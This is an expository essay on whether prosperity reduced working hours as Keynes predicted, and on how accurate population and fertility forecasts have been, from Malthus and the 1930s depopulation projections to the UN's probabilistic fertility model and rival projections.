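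Gethin and Saez (2026), however, call the idea that people work less as the world grows richer "entirely wrong" in *How Much Does the World Work?* Their database, described in *Global Working Hours* (2025), covers 160 countries with 97% of the world's population. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025) reports that adults in their data work an average of 23 hours a week in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. Fukui calculates an elasticity of −0.08 from Gethin and Saez's data, about half of what Bick and colleagues found.

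Gethin and Saez find almost no relationship between a country's income and the total hours worked by people aged 20 to 59. Ramey and Francis had found level hours among Americans of prime working age, and Gethin and Saez find the same pattern in many other countries, because men work shorter hours as countries develop while more women take jobs. Teenagers and people over 60 do work much less in rich countries, but national income no longer predicts their hours once Gethin and Saez allow for school attendance and pension coverage.

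The two teams disagree mostly about poor countries, since their averages for rich ones are only about an hour apart. Bick and colleagues applied strict rules that made their surveys easier to compare but left few poor countries. The published version of their chart, which Fukui reproduces, has only 11 in the bottom third, ranging from about 24 hours in Malawi, Rwanda and Uganda to almost 40 in Cambodia, so a few countries can shift the average a lot. The teams also group countries by income differently.

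They also measure prosperity differently. Gethin and Saez compare hours with output per adult, which is higher when people work longer hours. This partly hides any tendency for richer people to work less. Bick and colleagues avoid the problem by using output per hour, but a survey that overstates a country's hours then makes it look both more hard-working and less productive, which exaggerates the tendency. The true elasticity may lie between −0.08 and −0.15. If output per hour rose tenfold, that range would imply 17% to 29% fewer hours, while the elasticity in Keynes's eightfold case would imply 56% fewer.

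The teams' deeper disagreement is about what counts as an effect of income. Gethin and Saez argue that the young and old work less in rich countries because governments chose to invest in education and pensions, rather than because incomes are higher. But countries can provide long schooling and generous pensions only if they can pay for them. Comparing countries with the same schools and pensions removes one of the main ways higher income could reduce work, so their result does not show that income is unimportant. It does show that much of the free time came from public decisions, which a model of one worker choosing her hours leaves out. Gethin's revised abstract for *Global Working Hours* is also more moderate than "entirely wrong", since it says hours per adult decline slightly as income rises.

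Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, tried to separate workers' preferences from one kind of public decision, taxes and benefits. The income effect accounts for about 71% of the relationship between income and hours in their simple model and about 80% in a more detailed one. They explain that it accounts for so much because output per hour is more than 16 times as high in the richest third of countries as in the poorest, while taxes as a share of the economy are only about twice as high. But they set the strength of the income effect to make the model match average hours. Anything that taxes and benefits do not explain, including the effects of working-time laws, therefore tends to show up as a preference for leisure.

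### Testing the explanations

*A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"* (Holt, 2024) summarises six explanations of Keynes's error collected by the economist Jörg Bibow. People may prefer consumption to leisure, or have expensive hobbies. They may care most about their position relative to others, enjoy their work more than people once did, or want the new goods that entrepreneurs keep developing. Inequality may also have left many people's basic needs unmet. None of the six explanations concerns labour law or pensions.

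**New goods.** New products can keep people working by giving them more to buy, but they can also make free time more attractive. Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) observe in *Cheap Thrills* that recreation prices and working hours have both fallen over the past century. Using data from rich countries, they estimate that cheaper recreation can explain a large part of the fall in hours.

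Computer games are a recent example. Young American men spent 60% more time on recreational computing in 2014–17 than in 2004–7, an increase of 2.7 hours a week, according to *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*. Their extra free time alone would have raised it by only 22%, which suggests that better games and computers attracted them. Anyone who had watched cars and radios spread in the 1920s could have predicted a stream of new goods, but it would have been much harder to predict whether people would work more to buy them or less to enjoy them.

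In the model, **competition for status** lowers σ and keeps hours up. If everyone's pay doubles, nobody moves ahead of their neighbours, so people who care about their position will value another pound almost as much as before. Keynes acknowledged that relative needs might be insatiable, but made his forecast as if they would hardly matter.

Competition for status does not easily explain the timing, however. The American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to just under 39 in 1970 and then stopped falling. Rivalry between neighbours could explain this only if it had grown much stronger around 1970. Friedman makes a similar objection to the idea that social conventions change too slowly for hours to fall, because the week had already shrunk by nearly half under the same conventions.

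**Unequal gains.** Friedman's explanation is that most Americans stopped gaining free time because they stopped getting much richer, and this fits the American dates. Median family income grew by 2.8% a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3% a year from 1973 to 2012, even though output per person kept rising. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of private-sector workers outside farming and supervisory jobs rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, and was $20.13 in 2013.

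Slow income growth explains only part of Keynes's error. Friedman calculates that the median family's income, at its average growth rate since 1947, would rise a little over 3.5-fold in a century. If working hours responded to income with the same elasticity as in Keynes's case of an eightfold rise, even this smaller rise would cut the 47-hour week of 1930 to about 23 hours, but the average week in 2012 was 38.5 hours.

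Highly educated British men came to work longer days than the less educated, although the highest earners should have cut their hours most if low pay growth was keeping people at work. Bick and colleagues found that better-paid workers worked fewer hours in most countries, but that in the richest countries hours were level or rose with pay. Highly educated men did gain free time later in life. Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old British man with a degree in 2011 could expect 5.5 more years of retirement than one without qualifications, and about 42,000 more hours of leisure over his life.

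Keynes could not have known that inequality would widen after the 1960s, but he could have kept it from undermining his forecast by predicting what people would do once a typical family, rather than the average person, was eight times as rich.

One possible reason is that work has become far less unpleasant. Friedman notes that farmers and farm labourers made up about 45% of American workers in 1870 and make up about 1% now. Professionals and managers went from under 5% of the workforce to more than a third. *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* (Epstein and Kimball, 2021) shows that if jobs keep getting more pleasant, hours can stay roughly constant even when the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect.

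More enjoyable work could help explain why educated men work so much. Birinci and colleagues estimate that hours outside the United States rose after 2000 partly because people came to dislike work less. But they infer that dislike from how much people work, so their estimate is weak evidence that jobs improved. The timing is also a problem, because Americans were leaving farms and dangerous factories long before 1970, while the working week was still shrinking quickly. Keynes could have seen that shift in the occupational statistics of his day, but he had no way to measure how much longer people would work because they enjoyed it.

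Laws, unions and pension systems explain the differences in working hours between rich countries better than income does. Andreescu and colleagues put output per hour at 55 to 60 euros in the United States, Sweden, Germany and France. Yet in the surveys Bick and colleagues used, mostly from around 2005, American adults worked an average of 24.4 hours a week and French adults about 16. In their 2019 paper, Bick and colleagues accept that taxes and benefits may be the main reason hours differ among advanced economies.

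Gethin and Saez find that countries with higher taxes on labour have shorter working hours, but that this link disappears once they account for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs, which come with contracts and legal protections. According to NBER's summary, working hours are about 20% lower in countries with the strictest rules, such as France, than in countries with none. These are correlations, and voters who already want more free time may elect governments that limit hours. Even so, a worker whose employer offers only full-time jobs cannot choose a 15-hour week, even if she cares little about earning more.

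Institutions also help explain when working hours fell. Andreescu and colleagues find that most of the worldwide fall came between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were growing stronger, which is why they call their estimate a "political" elasticity. Economies also grew fast during much of that period, so the timing alone doesn't show how much unions contributed. But after 1980, the fall in hours slowed even though output per hour kept rising.

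Pensions shortened working lives but gave people a reason to keep working full weeks until they retired. Crafts argues that British men had to save for a much longer old age, since life expectancy at 65 rose from 11.4 years in 1931 to 18.3 in 2011. Maintaining the same standard of living in retirement therefore took about 1.6 times the savings. In his example, a man of 55 is due a pension of two thirds of his final salary. If he worked half-time until 65, he would lose wages and pension worth 8.8 years' full pay at 1931 life expectancy, and 11.0 years' at 2011 life expectancy.

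When Keynes wrote, Britain had already set its state pension age for men at 65, in 1928, and a few workers had company pensions. A careful forecaster could have predicted that people would take part of their new wealth as retirement. Predicting the working week would have been harder, because it required forecasting union strength and labour law in each country for the rest of the century. A forecaster who knew that French and American workers would one day produce about the same amount per hour could not have inferred from this that French adults would work a third less.

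## Did forecasters foresee what prosperity would do to family size?

Keynes was right that people would work less as they grew richer, but he greatly overestimated how much less. The English clergyman Thomas Malthus, the most famous forecaster of family size, got even the direction wrong. He argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that people would respond to plenty by marrying earlier and raising more children, until the plenty was used up. He thought this ruled out any society whose members all lived in "ease, happiness, and comparative leisure".

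Malthus assumed that people would always need food and that "the passion between the sexes" would stay about as strong. In the United States, where land was plentiful and people married young, the population was doubling every 25 years. He supposed that British farmers could at best raise annual food production by the size of the existing harvest every 25 years. If nothing checked population growth, he calculated, Britain's population would rise from seven million to 112 million within a century, but there would be food for only 35 million.

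Malthus expected falling wages to stop Britain's population growth long before it reached 112 million. In his example, seven million people live comfortably and have enough children to bring their number to eight million. More labourers then compete for work, so wages fall while food becomes more expensive. Couples put off marriage, and the population stops growing. But cheap labour also encourages farmers to plough new land and manure the old, until food is plentiful enough for labourers to marry early again. In this theory, a rise in income lasts only until the extra children grow up.

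Hard times could reduce births. In the sixth edition of the essay (1826), Malthus reported that births in Rochdale, near Manchester, had halved from 746 in 1792 to 373 in 1794, after the outbreak of war cut off credit and demand for manufactures. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield later found that English marriages had tended to follow real wages for centuries before he wrote. Malthus's mistake was to expect this pattern to hold through generations of growth.

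Malthus allowed for restraint. In 1798 he described men who put off marriage because they feared losing their rank, working harder or having to ask for charity. By 1826 he thought labourers with a "decided taste" for comforts would not usually respond to good wages by marrying early. He estimated that England's wealth had more than quadrupled since the reign of Elizabeth I, while its population had a little more than doubled. He also thought people acquired this taste only where food was fairly scarce. Where a labourer could feed his family with two or three days' work a week, he would often choose idleness over better clothes and lodging. This later version is closer to what happened but much harder to score as a forecast, since higher wages could lead to children, comforts or idleness, depending on tastes nobody could measure in advance.

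The Marquis de Condorcet, one of the writers Malthus set out to refute, anticipated the change in family size better than Malthus did. According to Lutz (2025), in *Three Demographic Theories with Predictive Power*, Condorcet believed that education and the emancipation of women would lower both birth and death rates. He was right about the direction, though he gave no figure or date.

Births in western Europe began a lasting fall around 1880, and by the 1920s couples averaged about two children, according to the encyclopedia article *Fertility Transition, Socioeconomic Determinants of*. Arthur Campbell reported in *The Expected Growth of Population in the United States* (c. 1959) that American wives born in the early 1870s had about 4.4 children, and those born between 1906 and 1910 had 2.4. The fall later spread to most of the world. Mexican women could expect about seven children in 1970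 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* (2025). South Korea's total fertility rate fell from 4.5 to 0.75 between 1970 and 2024, while the country went from poor to rich.

### Why richer parents had fewer children

The economist Gary Becker offered the best-known economic explanation in 1960. He pointed out that parents choose how much to spend on each child as well as how many to have, much as a richer family may buy a better car instead of a second one. He called spending per child "quality" and expected it to rise with income much faster than the number of children. He still thought then that richer couples would want slightly more children, and suspected they had fewer mainly because they knew more about contraception.

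In 1973 Becker and H. Gregg Lewis showed how the number of children parents have and the amount they spend on each affect each other. Spending more on each child makes another child more expensive. A couple who spend £5,000 a year on each of their four children would pay £5,000 a year for a fifth, but £15,000 if they decided that each child needed that much. Having fewer children also makes it cheaper to spend more on each, since an extra £1,000 per child costs £4,000 with four children and £2,000 with two. A modest shift in what parents want for each child can therefore cause a large fall in the number they have.

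Parents' time is the other part of the explanation. The more a mother earns, the more pay she loses by taking time off for a child, so the income and substitution effects work against each other, as they do with working hours. The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, says the cost of having children rose as more women built careers. The economist Matthias Doepke told Scientific American that parents haven't withdrawn from parenting: "we concentrate all this investment, all these hours, on fewer children."

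Around 140 BC, the Greek historian Polybius was already complaining that his countrymen were refusing to marry, or were raising only one or two children in order to leave them rich. Wyman quotes the passage in *The Projection Problem* (2003) as an early example of alarm about depopulation.

Becker published his account some eighty years after European births had begun to fall, and forecasters could not have predicted the effect of prosperity on family size from it alone. They would also have needed to know how strongly parents would respond to the earnings they lose while caring for children, and how much more parents would want to spend on each child. The account does imply that a lottery prize should encourage births more than a pay rise would, because a prize doesn't increase the earnings parents lose.

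Other researchers doubt that income was the main cause of smaller families. Lutz argues that schooling came first, because couples must see family size as something they can plan before they can limit it. In countries where few people could count well, women were more likely to leave how many children they had to fate. Wyman lists other possible causes, including falling infant mortality, city life and family planning programmes, and notes that scholars still argue fiercely about them. Most of these changes accompanied growth, so it's hard to tell from the historical record what income alone would have done.

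### The depopulation forecasts and the baby boom

By the 1930s demographers knew that births had fallen as countries grew richer, and many expected them to keep falling. Crafts calls the British demographer Enid Charles's 1935 predictions the best known. One of her three variants put the population of England and Wales at 33.6 million in 2035, down from about 40.6 million, and critics thought this too high. Two years later Britain's Population Investigation Committee calculated that if recent trends in births and deaths continued, the population would fall to 17.7 million in 2000, 8.4 million in 2020 and 4.4 million in the 2030s. The Waikato Times' *Declining Population* (1937) reported these figures and described a future of dying towns and almost silent industry.

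England and Wales had 61.8 million people in 2024, according to the Centre for Social Justice's *"Death Day" marks new era as deaths set to overtake births*. Immigration explains only part of Charles's error, since about five in six residents in 2021 were born in the United Kingdom. She also underestimated how long people would live. She thought life expectancy would reach its limit of 68.3 years in 1965, but by 2011 it was 79 for men.

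American demographers had a more careful method, which Pascal Whelpton first applied to the whole country in 1927. He projected births, deaths and migration separately for each age and sex, then added up the results. His population forecast was 4.6% too high by 1940, because he hadn't foreseen how few children people would have in the Depression. It was within 0.5% of the true figure in 1950, and 4.3% too low by 1955. Campbell explains that the forecast was close in 1950 because Whelpton had overestimated births in the 1930s and underestimated them after the war, and the two errors briefly cancelled out.

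Whelpton and his colleague Warren Thompson lowered their forecasts during the Depression. Their low estimate of 1932 was that the American population would peak at 136.5 million in 1956 and then shrink, and their medium estimate was that it would level off at about 156 million around 1980. By 1934 even the low estimate was about 300,000 too high. The agricultural economist O. E. Baker therefore made a more pessimistic projection in *Agricultural Implications of the Population Prospect in the U.S.A.* (1935). He assumed that births would keep falling by 60,000 a year, as they had for a decade, until they matched deaths. After that, he used the rate of decline that another researcher had forecast for Britain. Baker concluded that "any reasonable estimate" implied a stationary population for the next 25 to 50 years.

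In 1945 and 1946, Whelpton and two colleagues prepared seven population projections for the Census Bureau to give a range instead of a single figure. The projections for 1970 ran from 152 to 177 million. The actual population passed the top of that range in about 1959.

| Forecast of the US population | Year forecast | Forecast (millions) | Actual (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Whelpton, low (1932) | 1980 | 126.5 | 227 | −44% |
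| Thompson and Whelpton, medium (1932) | 1980 | 156 | 227 | −31% |
| Births falling by 60,000 a year (1934) | 1987 | 96 | 242 | −60% |
| Census Bureau, lowest series (1945–46) | 1970 | 152 | 203 | −25% |
| Census Bureau, highest series (1945–46) | 1970 | 177 | 203 | −13% |

The forecasters failed to predict the baby boom. Even their highest post-war series underestimated births by 18% for 1945–49 and 27% for 1950–54. In the medium series, they assumed birth rates would resume their long decline after a brief wartime rise.

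Campbell thought the error was mostly about timing. Many couples had put off marriage and children during the Depression and the war, and had them afterwards. Meanwhile, younger women were marrying earlier and having their children sooner. The annual total fertility rate rose by about 70%, from about 2.2 in the mid-1930s to 3.7 in 1957, but the number of children that wives would have over their lives rose only from 2.4 to about three. The forecasters had mistaken a delay for a permanent fall. They had also treated the low births of a temporary economic slump as part of the long decline that came with prosperity.

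In "Pitfalls in Population Forecasts and Projections" (1950), the statistician Harold Dorn objected that population forecasters' elaborate calculations still depended on extending recent birth rates. Demographers preferred to call their results "projections", meaning only what would follow from stated assumptions, but the public used them as forecasts.

Campbell and his colleagues tried to improve population forecasts by asking women how many children they expected to have. In a 1955 national sample of white wives aged 18 to 39, the younger ones expected about three on average. The researchers used this to forecast a US population of 312 million by 2000 and 575 million by 2050. The women's expectations were accurate for their own generation, which had about three children each, but their daughters had about two.

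The 2000 census counted 281 million, so the forecast was only 11% too high after four decades. But it was wrong about how many children people would have. Campbell expected 20 to 22 births a year per thousand people for the rest of the century, and his low case was 15 to 17. By the mid-1970s the rate had fallen below 15. Immigration was much higher than he had assumed, which offset much of the shortfall in births.

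Official forecasters repeatedly failed to foresee changes in population trends. According to Wyman, the American population in 1975 was lower than the lowest forecast the Census Bureau had made four years earlier. Gavin Ross found that Britain's official forecasts rose rapidly between 1956 and 1966 and then fell steadily until 1975, mainly because of uncertainty about births. The Census Bureau study *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections* concluded that assuming no change had often worked better than the Bureau's own assumptions.

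### Notestein and the demographic transition

While most of his colleagues worried about population decline in the West, Frank Notestein of Princeton asked what would happen elsewhere. He helped develop the theory of the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high death and birth rates to low ones. *Summary of the Demographic Background of Problems of Undeveloped Areas* (1948) explains why the population grows so much during this transition. Stable government, better farming and a little sanitation reduce deaths quickly, without much change in how people live. Births depend on custom and belief, and fall only later. In Europe they fell as families moved to cities, where relatives and neighbours had less influence over them and parents wanted to give a few children a better start.

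Notestein was right that births would fall, as they have in nearly every country that has industrialised. But in 1945 he gave 3.3 billion as a realistic world population for 2000, and the actual figure was 6.1 billion. The population started at about 2.2 billion, so it grew by three and a half times as much as he expected. Lutz explains that deaths fell much faster than Notestein had assumed and births fell more slowly, both of which made his figure too low.

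He did no better on rich countries. He forecast that North America would have 176 million people in 2000, but it had about 306 million. *Population Facts and Policies in Great Britain* reports that he and his colleagues expected the population of England and Wales to fall from 41.1 million in 1945 to 37.1 million in 1970, but it rose to about 49 million.

Notestein was also too pessimistic about how quickly births could fall. He observed in 1948 that no country had completed the transition in less than a century, though he thought careful planning might speed it up. Japan halved its birth rate between 1947 and 1957, and Iran's fertility rate fell from nearly seven births per woman to under two in less than twenty years. Notestein expected catastrophes to check growth in much of Asia, and worried that the Indonesian island of Java might have to support 1,500 people per square mile by 2000.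 Java had about 2,400 by then, and Indonesian women were having about two and a half children each.

Prosperity probably does not explain all of this. To reduce births, China used coercion and Iran ran a national campaign. Wyman notes that soldiers accompanied family planning workers into Indonesian villages. Wyman also says that demographers' alarm led governments and activists to promote smaller families, so some of the forecasts may have helped prevent what they described.

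Lutz argues that the theory's only firm prediction is that the transition won't reverse. Once couples commonly stop having children after reaching the number they want, he says, a society does not return to uncontrolled childbearing. He contrasts this with *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study for the Club of Rome in which dwindling resources made birth rates rise again after a global crash in 2017. But Lutz's prediction is weak because it allows birth rates to rise or fall as long as couples control them, so it is consistent with families of one child or three.

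Wyman, who had collected many failed forecasts, thought in 2003 that the decline in fertility might stop as naturally at three children per woman as at two. He pointed to Argentina, where the rate had been about three for almost fifty years, and Bangladesh, where it had levelled off at about 3.3. Fertility has since fallen to a little over two in Bangladesh and well below two in Argentina.

### Famine and a second baby boom

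In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever governments did. Famines in that decade probably killed a few million. The Ehrlichs were right that the population would keep growing fast, and it has since more than doubled to over eight billion. But they failed to anticipate advances in farming and medicine, according to Scientific American. They were writing when population growth was close to its peak rate. Women then had about five children on average, and now have fewer than half as many. Like Malthus, the Ehrlichs underestimated both how much food farmers could grow and how far couples would limit their families.

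The economist Richard Easterlin used a theory that could explain the baby boom to predict another. He argued that young adults compare what they can earn with the standard of living they grew up with. Americans born in the 1930s grew up with little, and because their generation was small, they faced less competition for good jobs. They felt well off, married early and had large families. Their children belonged to a huge generation, grew up in comfort and struggled to match it when they all looked for work in the 1970s, so they had fewer children. Because the next generation would be small again, Easterlin expected births to recover in the 1980s as its members reached adulthood.

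Easterlin was right that American fertility would rise and roughly right about when, but he badly overestimated how much. The fertility rate stayed at around 1.8 births per woman for most of the 1980s and then rose to about 2.1 in 1990, far below the 3.7 of 1957. It then levelled off, even though the small generation was still entering adulthood. Some of the rise came from older women having children they had postponed, which Easterlin's theory doesn't explain.

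William Butz and Michael Ward, economists with a rival theory, had argued in 1979 that the relationship between booms and births was changing. When few wives had jobs, a boom raised husbands' pay and made children easier to afford. Once many wives worked, a boom also raised the pay they would lose by having children, and births could fall. This could explain why relative income mattered less to the generation of the 1980s than to its grandparents. But births rose during the boom at the end of that decade, so their theory wasn't a reliable guide either.

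### Totals that hide errors

The United Nations forecast world population more accurately than Notestein did. In 1958 it projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was only 3% too high. But the total was close because large regional errors offset each other. The UN expected about 520 million people in Africa, which had over 800 million, and about 380 million in the Soviet Union, whose former republics had fewer than 300 million. Notestein's errors didn't offset each other in this way, and his forecasts were too low for both North America and the world as a whole.

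A forecast of total population a few years ahead can also be nearly right when its forecast of births is badly wrong, because most people who will be alive in ten years are alive already. Americans had about 20 million babies between 1950 and 1954. The Census Bureau's highest projection was 27% too low, so it missed more than five million of them. Those children were over a quarter of all under-fives, but only about 3% of the population.

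Whelpton's 1927 forecast of the total population in 1950 was almost exactly right, but its age breakdown was wrong. He had expected more births in the 1930s than there were, and fewer in the late 1940s. A school board that relied on his figures in 1950 would have prepared for too many teenagers and too few children starting school.

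## Do modern population forecasts do better?

Demographers still use Whelpton's age-by-age method, which the United Nations applies to 237 countries and areas. Since the missed baby boom, forecasters have mainly changed how they choose future birth rates and how they express their uncertainty.

As late as 2008, UN analysts picked most countries' future birth rates from three ready-made patterns of decline. They also published high and low variants, half a child per woman above and below the main projection, without saying how likely these were. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes the statistical model that replaced this procedure. The UN took its central fertility forecasts from the model in 2010 and adopted the full method, with probabilities, in 2015.

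### How the United Nations projects births

The UN models a country's fertility as a high plateau followed by a long decline and a partial recovery. Every country has left the plateau, so the UN only needs to project the decline and the recovery.

During the decline, how fast fertility falls each year depends mainly on how high it still is, and the fall usually slows as the rate approaches replacement level. The model estimates a curve for this relationship in each country, using the country's own past and other countries' experience. Other countries' experience matters most where the decline has only just begun. Departures from the curve also tend to persist. In the yearly version of the model, set out in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery, 2022), about 70% of any departure carries over to the next year.

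A country enters the recovery phase once its rate has risen for two five-year periods in a row while below two births per woman. By 2023, 39 countries and territories had met this test, according to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). They included Japan, Germany and the United States, but not South Korea. From then on, the model pulls fertility towards a long-run level:

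next rate = μ + ρ × (current rate − μ) + random error

Here μ is the long-run level, and ρ is the share of the gap that remains after each step.

In 2014 Raftery and colleagues set the long-run level, μ, at 2.1 births per woman for every country. They estimated ρ, the share of the gap from that level that remains after each five-year step, at 0.89. A country with 1.3 births per woman starts 0.8 below the long-run level. After five years the gap is 0.71, so the central forecast is 1.39. After 50 years the gap is about 0.25, and the forecast is 1.85. The random error has a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives an 80% range of roughly 1.26 to 1.52 after five years.

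The result depends heavily on μ. The UN now estimates a separate long-run level for each country, and these levels average 1.62 across the 39 countries that have entered the recovery phase. With that value and the same ρ, the country in the example would reach only 1.52 after 50 years.

The UN simulates 2,000 possible futures for each country to produce its probability ranges. The average of these futures is the main projection, and the middle 80% form the 80% range. South Korea's simulated futures start in the decline phase, but all eventually switch to recovery.

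### How accurate is the model?

Researchers test the model by giving it only data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with what followed. One such test, in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (2018), showed that the UN's method at the time was overconfident. Its 80% ranges contained 74.0% of the actual fertility rates, and its 95% ranges contained 86.7%, so 13.3% of the rates fell outside the wider ranges instead of the expected 5%.

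The method had treated past fertility rates as exact, although in many countries they come from surveys and censuses that disagree. An improved version that allowed for this was much better calibrated, with ranges that contained 79.6% and 94.5% of outcomes. The average error barely changed, falling from 0.250 births per woman to 0.242.

*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) tested the UN's fertility model on 144 countries and territories, forecasting 15 years ahead from 1995, 2000 and 2006. In a typical country, the forecasts missed by an average of 0.17 births per woman, or about 9%. Extending each country's recent trend gave an error of 12.6%. A fairly simple regression using only the current rate and its last three yearly changes had an error of 8.3%, slightly better than the UN's model.

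An error of 9% is far smaller than the Census Bureau's errors during the baby boom. But this comparison is between a typical error and a famous failure, and few countries had anything like a baby boom between 1995 and 2021. The model's designers also had an advantage over forecasters working in 1995 or 2000, because they already knew that fertility in many European countries had recovered in the 2000s.

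Across all countries, the UN model's ranges contained about the stated share of outcomes, but its errors depended on a country's fertility at the start. Where fertility started at or above 2.1 births per woman, the forecasts were too low by 0.09 on average. Where it started below 1.5, they were too high by 0.08 on average, and by 0.12 in the last five years of the 15-year period.

The ranges were least reliable for countries that started between 1.5 and 2.1. In those countries, nearly 20% of outcomes fell below the 80% range, about twice the expected share. By the last five years, the 80% ranges contained only about 63% of outcomes.

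The forecasts from 2006 include errors in both directions. South Korea had fewer than 1.2 births per woman that year, and the model forecast a recovery, but the rate fell below one. The forecasts for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao were wrong in the same way. The model forecast a lasting recovery in Japan, but fertility rose only briefly and was close to its 2006 level again by 2021. American fertility had been rising before 2006 and then fell further than the model forecast. In Kazakhstan, the model forecast a fall, but fertility rose. The forecasts were better for Romania, Germany and Slovenia, where fertility did recover.

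Ciganda and colleagues connect the four East Asian errors to marriage. People there were marrying later or not at all, and unlike many Europeans, they seldom had children outside marriage. When habits change across a whole region, forecasts for several countries fail together, so a test on 144 countries provides less evidence than 144 independent tests would.

Forecasts for 2100 can only be compared with later revisions. The United Nations (2024) expects 10.2 billion people in that year, 700 million fewer than it did a decade earlier. Over the same decade, it raised the probability that world population will peak this century from around 30% to 80%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who starts at 30% can later reach 80% up to three times in eight, so this change alone doesn't prove that the earlier figure was wrong.

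The UN has usually revised its projections every two years, but in October 2026 its Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

### The recovery that did not last

When Raftery and colleagues described the model in 2014, they supported its recovery phase with a well-known finding by Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari. Their 2009 *Nature* paper, "Advances in development reverse fertility declines", compared fertility with the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy in a score from 0 to 1. In 1975 more developed countries had lower fertility across the whole scale. By 2005, among countries scoring above roughly 0.9, the more developed ones tended to have slightly more children, though Japan and South Korea were exceptions.

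The finding suggested that very rich societies might return to larger families, but fertility in many of them soon began to fall again. In 2021 the demographer Hampton Gaddy repeated the analysis with another decade of data and found no relationship between development and recoveries from low fertility.

In a 2026 commentary, summarised by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz used data up to 2023 and found that countries with higher development scores now clearly tend to have lower fertility. Fertility fell unexpectedly steeply even in the Nordic countries, which many people had seen as models for combining work with family life.

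Much of the earlier recovery seems to have been due to timing. Europeans had been having children later and later, which temporarily lowered the annual rate. When this postponement slowed in the 2000s, the rate rose. Some forecasters apparently mistook this rise for a lasting recovery, the opposite of the mistake forecasters had made in the 1930s.

But people having children later can't explain all of the decline that followed. Kishenin, Zinina and Maksimova (2024), in *The intensity of fertility decline is increasing worldwide*, adjusted recent fertility rates for changes in when people have children and concluded that people were also having fewer of them.

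Ciganda and colleagues, who include Myrskylä, counted how many recoveries had lasted. By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 in 55 of the countries and territories they studied. In 40 of these it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of the 40 have since dropped back below 1.5. Several recoveries peaked in 2015 or 2021, just as the 15-year test periods ended, so the tests probably make the UN's model look better than tests ending a few years later would.

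### The dispute over a rebound

Two other institutions publish widely used projections. IIASA and its partners divide each population by education and ask panels of demographers to judge where fertility will settle. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, projects fertility from women's education, access to contraception, child mortality and population density.

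The UN projects about 1.8 births per woman worldwide at the end of the century, IIASA about 1.7 and IHME 1.59. Replacement level is 2.1, so each generation would be about 14% smaller than the last at the UN's rate and 24% smaller at IHME's.

We will be able to score their forecasts for 2038 much sooner. Ciganda and colleagues compared these forecasts, along with those from their own neural network, across 130 countries and territories. The network learned from past fertility rates without assuming that fertility would recover.

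| | Average births per woman | Places below 1.5 | Places below 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in 2023 | 1.98 | 44 | 19 |
| UN forecast for 2038 | 1.81 | 42 | 11 |
| Neural network forecast for 2038 | 1.76 | 58 | 12 |
| IHME forecast for 2038 | 1.66 | 57 | 24 |

The UN expects very low fertility to become slightly less common, while IHME and the neural network both forecast that it will spread. The UN might be wrong, because in the historical tests, fertility rose on average over 15 years only where it had started below about 1.5. The UN's model forecasts rises for countries starting as high as 1.66.

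The UN expects only a small rebound in fertility in the countries whose populations have already peaked. The Honest Broker's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse Than You Think* (2025) quotes its forecast that the rate for these countries as a group will rise gradually to 1.4 births per woman by 2100, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 1.8. Britain's Office for National Statistics assumes a similarly modest rise, from 1.38 in 2029 to 1.42 in 2049. Most of the change in the UN's world projection comes from elsewhere. According to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about global fertility trends*, the UN expects Africa's rate to halve from 4.0 to 2.0 by 2100, while Europe's rises only slightly from 1.4.

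The UN defends its forecast of a fertility rebound by pointing to the 39 countries that have already had one. It also expects progress towards gender equality and better opportunities for young people, which should make it easier to have children. Kishenin and colleagues give this some support, noting that rich countries with more gender equality tend to have higher fertility. But fertility is below replacement level even in the most equal countries.

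Critics object that countries enter the recovery phase of the UN's model only after their fertility has risen. The model's estimates of what happens after very low fertility therefore come almost entirely from countries that recovered. In 2012 the demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu argued that Europe's experience might not apply to South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, where surveys gave little sign that people wanted more children. When Raftery and colleagues let the long-run fertility level differ between countries, Singapore's fell from 2.1 to 1.5, which partly supported the objection.

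Some demographers also fear a "low-fertility trap", in which small families become normal and young people then want fewer children themselves. Kishenin and colleagues report that a growing number of people in parts of East Asia intend to have only one child. Even if women there stopped postponing births, the fertility rate might settle at only 0.8 to 1.1 children per woman. Because of this possibility, the UN projects that fertility will stay low for some time in countries with no sign of recovery.

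The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde thinks the assumed rebound in fertility "does not make a lot of sense", according to The Honest Broker. In August 2026, he and Patrick Norrick estimated that world fertility had probably already fallen below replacement level. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

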